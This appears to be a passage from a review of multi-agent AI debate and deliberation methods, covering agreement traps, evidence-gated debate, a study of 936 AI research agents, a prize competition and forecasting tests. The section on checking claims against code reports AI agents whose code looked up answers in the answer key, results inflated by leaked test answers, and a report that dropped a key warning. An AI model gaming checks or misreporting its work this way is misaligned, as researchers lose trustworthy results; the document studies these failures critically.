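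When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the agents agreed on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. The judge's accuracy was about 63%, so more than a third of the agreements must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps". The fact that two agents agreed was almost uninformative, since they nearly always did, but which answer they agreed on was some evidence. An observer who gave each of the two original answers a 50% chance of being right could raise that to about 63% for the agreed one, a likelihood ratio of 1.7.

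The agents' willingness to change their answers helps explain the errors. The next table shows how often each agent gave up its answer when a turn began with the two in disagreement. It is calculated from percentages that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Agent | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
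| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o conceded almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so its concessions were little evidence that the other agent was right. Only Kimi K2 Thinking was much more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones, and the joint search worked better with the pair that included it.

The agents' stated confidence did not reliably show when they had agreed on a wrong answer. The squared error of their confidence averaged roughly 0.1 when they kept or adopted a right answer and 0.5 when they kept or adopted a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues describe this as good calibration in the first case and poor in the second. But an agent that always reported high confidence, which the researchers counted as 75%, would have similar squared errors of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong.

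It is also unclear how much the search for a crux contributed. In both comparison formats with two agents, each agent had to keep its original answer. The benefit might have come from letting agents change their minds, which ordinary open deliberation also allows. A test of the search's effect would compare the protocol with open deliberation in which agents exchange the same number of messages but are not told to look for a crux.

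Jiang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the protocol that rests mostly on how little it asks of the judge. If the judge accepts any answer the agents agree on, then approximately:

accuracy = P(agents agree on the right answer) + P(agents still disagree) × P(judge picks the right side)

Agents assigned to opposite sides of a debate still disagree when it ends, so accuracy depends entirely on the judge. Agents that search jointly for an answer rarely end up disagreeing, so accuracy depends almost entirely on them. Joint search should therefore help when the judge is weak and the agents are well calibrated. In the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, joint search beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate won by about 3 points with stronger ones.

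The protocol also does not address errors the agents share, because it starts only when they disagree. On an open scientific question, two agents trained on the same literature might agree at once and never look for a crux.

### Controlling what agents may cite and when they stop

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, restrict the evidence that enters a debate. In each round, two agents give probabilities for the possible answers and cite passages to support them. A moderator program admits an argument only if it meets a threshold on each of two measures. The first is how closely the cited passages match the task, which the program calculates by comparing their meanings numerically. The second is the quality of the reasoning, which separate judge models score.

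The program first tells the agents to challenge each other aggressively. When progress slows, it raises both thresholds and switches to milder instructions, such as building on points of agreement. It ends the debate when the gap between the agents and their combined uncertainty have both stopped falling, as long as the evidence is still good enough.

Chang and Chang tested this on 1,500 medical cases in which models had to name a disease from a list of symptoms.

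| Method | First diagnosis correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1% | 0.187 |
| Vote of 20 answers | 73.9% | 0.196 |
| Debate with fixed instructions | 74.1% | 0.173 |
| Gated debate | 77.8% | 0.158 |

Without the gate on cited evidence, accuracy fell to 72.6%, about the same as a single model. It fell to 73.9% when the agents stayed aggressive throughout and to 71.8% when they stayed cooperative. In this case, a protocol that produced convergence also improved accuracy and calibration. But the models were 95% to 97% accurate when choosing from a list of the 30 diseases in the collection, so most of the errors in the main test came from having to name the disease without a list.

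One case shows how the form of an answer can exaggerate a disagreement. The patient had dengue fever. GPT-4o first gave dengue a 60% probability and split the rest between two similar infections, while Gemini gave 60% to "viral infection", a category that includes dengue. The measured disagreement was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rounds later it was 0.02, mainly because Gemini had started naming particular viruses, while GPT-4o still gave dengue 60%.

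Chang and Chang also measure how much of the cited evidence the agents share. If one agent cites six passages, the other cites five, and three are the same, the overlap is 3/8. They treat rising overlap combined with a falling gap as a sign of genuine convergence. Agents that cite the same passages may well agree for the same reasons, but their agreement should count as little more than one opinion, as with Alice and Bob after they read the same article.

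A second test used 619 news articles about political scandals, which Democrats and Republicans had rated for bias. It measured the average distance from the political centre, which was 0.12 for gated debate and 0.51 for an average of the two parties' ratings. But a program that called every article neutral would score 0, so the test rewards agents for rating an article near the centre even when it is biased.

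Chang and Chang prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between agents never widens and the debate eventually ends. The proof assumes that agents average their views, as in DeGroot's model, and averaging narrows the gap whether the agents are right or wrong.

Evidence gates could be riskier for an open question than for a diagnosis. Someone has to specify in advance what counts as relevant evidence, and an unexpected finding may not fit. A gate might keep out weak claims about the origin of COVID-19, but it might also exclude a finding that would have changed both agents' conclusions. Having different models check argument quality offers only limited protection. In a check on 100 items, replacing the judge models changed the winner in only 2% to 3% of cases, but judges can agree because they miss the same flaws.

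The gated debates also produced a list of information that could resolve the remaining uncertainty. For the dengue patient, the list included recent travel, a blood count and tests for the virus. The agents had none of this information, and further argument about the symptoms could not have supplied it.

### Checking claims against code and data

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives some idea of how much a new observation can add to an argument. It describes 936 AI research agents, run by 35 laboratories, that worked for twelve weeks, mostly on experiments with small language models. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, exchanged about 9,500 messages, and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory also founded a journal, with agents as editor and referees.

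The journal's referees initially read only the text of each submission. They found a known flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, then read corrected versions of all 16 and raised the same objection to 10. An objection was only 1.1 times as likely when the flaw was present as when it had been fixed. The corrected drafts disclosed the limitation, and the referees apparently could not distinguish a disclosed limitation from a hidden one.

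When the referees were unavailable, the agent editor read the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of it matched the accompanying text. In one submission, a program that was supposed to check answers was looking them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent examined its own submission, found that answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the submission. Without the leak, the method's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

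A guest editor went further and turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into short programs that tested them on the submitted data.

| Criticism | Tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' arguments helped identify what to test, and major criticisms overturned the conclusion more often than minor ones did. But a reader with only the text would have had about an even chance of correctly judging whether a major criticism overturned it. Running the code could settle the question if the program tested the criticism fairly.

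According to Times Higher Education, the researchers concluded that "interaction among agents was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour". Text-only reviews had missed errors in the experimental code, and agents often overstated null results. Maier reports that 68% of 552 abstracts reporting null results treated a lack of statistical significance as proof of no effect. Agents were much more reliable at checking whether a number matched its data than at explaining what the number meant.

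Other studies also find that auditors catch more flaws when they can see the underlying work, but still miss some. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites audits of two automated research systems in which a model found flaws far more reliably from logs and code than from the paper alone. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), however, three auditing models with access to the record of an agent's work all missed that its report had dropped an important warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes software for comparing papers with their code, warns that the two can match perfectly even when the experiment rests on a flawed assumption.

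Most disputed scientific questions are harder to check than these experiments on small language models, which anyone with the code can rerun. Agents debating the origin of COVID-19 can't rerun the first weeks of the pandemic in Wuhan, but they could still recalculate published odds, look for errors in the code behind a family tree of the virus, or compare a quotation with its source. Such checks might have exposed the coding error that inflated the odds of two separate jumps from animals to people, but they could not replace missing hospital or laboratory records.

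### A competition on COVID-19, black holes and eggs

The Future of Life Foundation ran a competition in 2026 for methods that use AI to investigate difficult questions and leave a record other people can build on. It set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000, with entries due by July 19. Entrants could submit a working tool, a written procedure, or a common format for sharing evidence and arguments. They did not have to run a debate or get agents to agree.

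The organizers chose three questions of different kinds. The first was the origin of COVID-19, which is still disputed. The record of Rootclaim's debate gave entrants many arguments to organize. The second was whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, could create a dangerous black hole. FLF considers it essentially settled that it could not, and wanted to see what that answer depends on. The third was whether eggs are good for people, which first requires deciding how many eggs, for whom, and compared with what.

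Including a settled question is useful because a method that organizes arguments for and against can make almost any question look evenly balanced. If the method presented the black hole risk and the origin of COVID-19 as equally uncertain, it would have failed to show how much stronger the evidence is on the black hole risk.

In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) list what a good system might do: trace each claim to its source, detect when several sources repeat the same claim, identify cruxes, flag correlated evidence that someone has treated as independent, and point out arguments that persuade more than they should. These functions address several problems with AI debates, including agents that count one source several times.

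The competition's *Judging Criteria* cover seven qualities. The most relevant is whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case than a careful investigation with existing AI tools would. The other six are whether the method works on other questions, whether others can extend its results, whether it would improve with better models, how clearly the entrants explain it, whether it resists manipulation, and whether it offers new insight into the problem. Judges were instructed to try out a tool on a question that interested them instead of relying on the entrant's description.

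The criteria don't cover whether a method reaches the right answer, and for COVID-19 nobody could have checked. Judges can see whether a system traces a claim correctly, but their impression that it improved their reasoning is weaker evidence. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who heard a single AI adviser became more confident without becoming more accurate. FLF could have measured the benefit by giving people test questions with known answers, some with the tool and some without it.

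### Scoring debates on forecasts

Agents can debate a question that nobody can answer yet, such as whether an event will happen by a certain date, and the experimenter can score their credences once the outcome is known. Sourbut and Jacobson suggest forecasting as a possible extension of the competition's methods, perhaps through contests between forecasting programs.

Forecasting questions avoid two problems with the tests on scientific claims. A model cannot have learned the outcome in training if the event had not yet happened when it was trained. The event also determines the correct answer, whereas the labels in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues came from much the same literature as the evidence for the true side.

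Some models already forecast well enough to make such tests worthwhile. In a 2025 contest run with the forecasting site Metaculus, the two best AI entries placed 9th and 11th among 2,975 participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. Luck may partly explain their ranks, since they are the best results from a group of AI entries. The ranks also don't show whether discussion with other agents would have improved the forecasts.

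A proper test of deliberation would first have every agent forecast alone. The agents would then deliberate on a random half of the questions and reconsider the other half alone, with the same amount of computation and the same access to search. The experimenter would compare the Brier scores for the two halves and check whether deliberation beat a simple average of the first forecasts.

Suppose two agents start at 55% and 65% on each of many events, then deliberate and agree on 75%. The table compares the Brier scores of their average first forecast (60%) and their agreed forecast.

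| Events that happen | Average first forecast (60%) | Agreed forecast (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of them | 0.210 | 0.188 |
| 65% of them | 0.230 | 0.238 |

The agents converge identically in both rows, but their agreement improves the forecasts in one and makes them worse in the other. The differences are small, so a test needs many questions. Even if 75% of the events happen, the expected improvement would reach twice its standard error only after about 130 unrelated questions. Questions about the same election or war are related, so an experimenter would need more of those. The same scores could show whether confidence weighting and varied starting answers, which helped on some test questions, also help with forecasts.

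There is no set date when we will learn the answer to a question about a past event, such as how an epidemic started. But agents can forecast observations that would be more likely under one explanation than another, such as whether researchers will find a close relative of the virus in farmed animals by 2030. Before anyone knows the result, the agents would state how likely that finding is under each proposed origin.

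Suppose one agent gives a natural origin 40% and another gives it 80%, and both say in advance that a particular finding would be four times as likely if the origin was natural. If researchers make the finding, the two agents should move to 73% and 94%. The gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to 21 because of a new observation whose weight they had agreed on beforehand. If researchers don't make the finding by 2030, both agents should lower their credence in a natural origin by an amount that depends on how likely the finding was under each origin.

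It is hard to find observations that matter this much and will arrive soon. Even one of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found about AI risk was expected to narrow the gap only slightly. Agents may also forecast near-term findings well and still be wrong about the origin.
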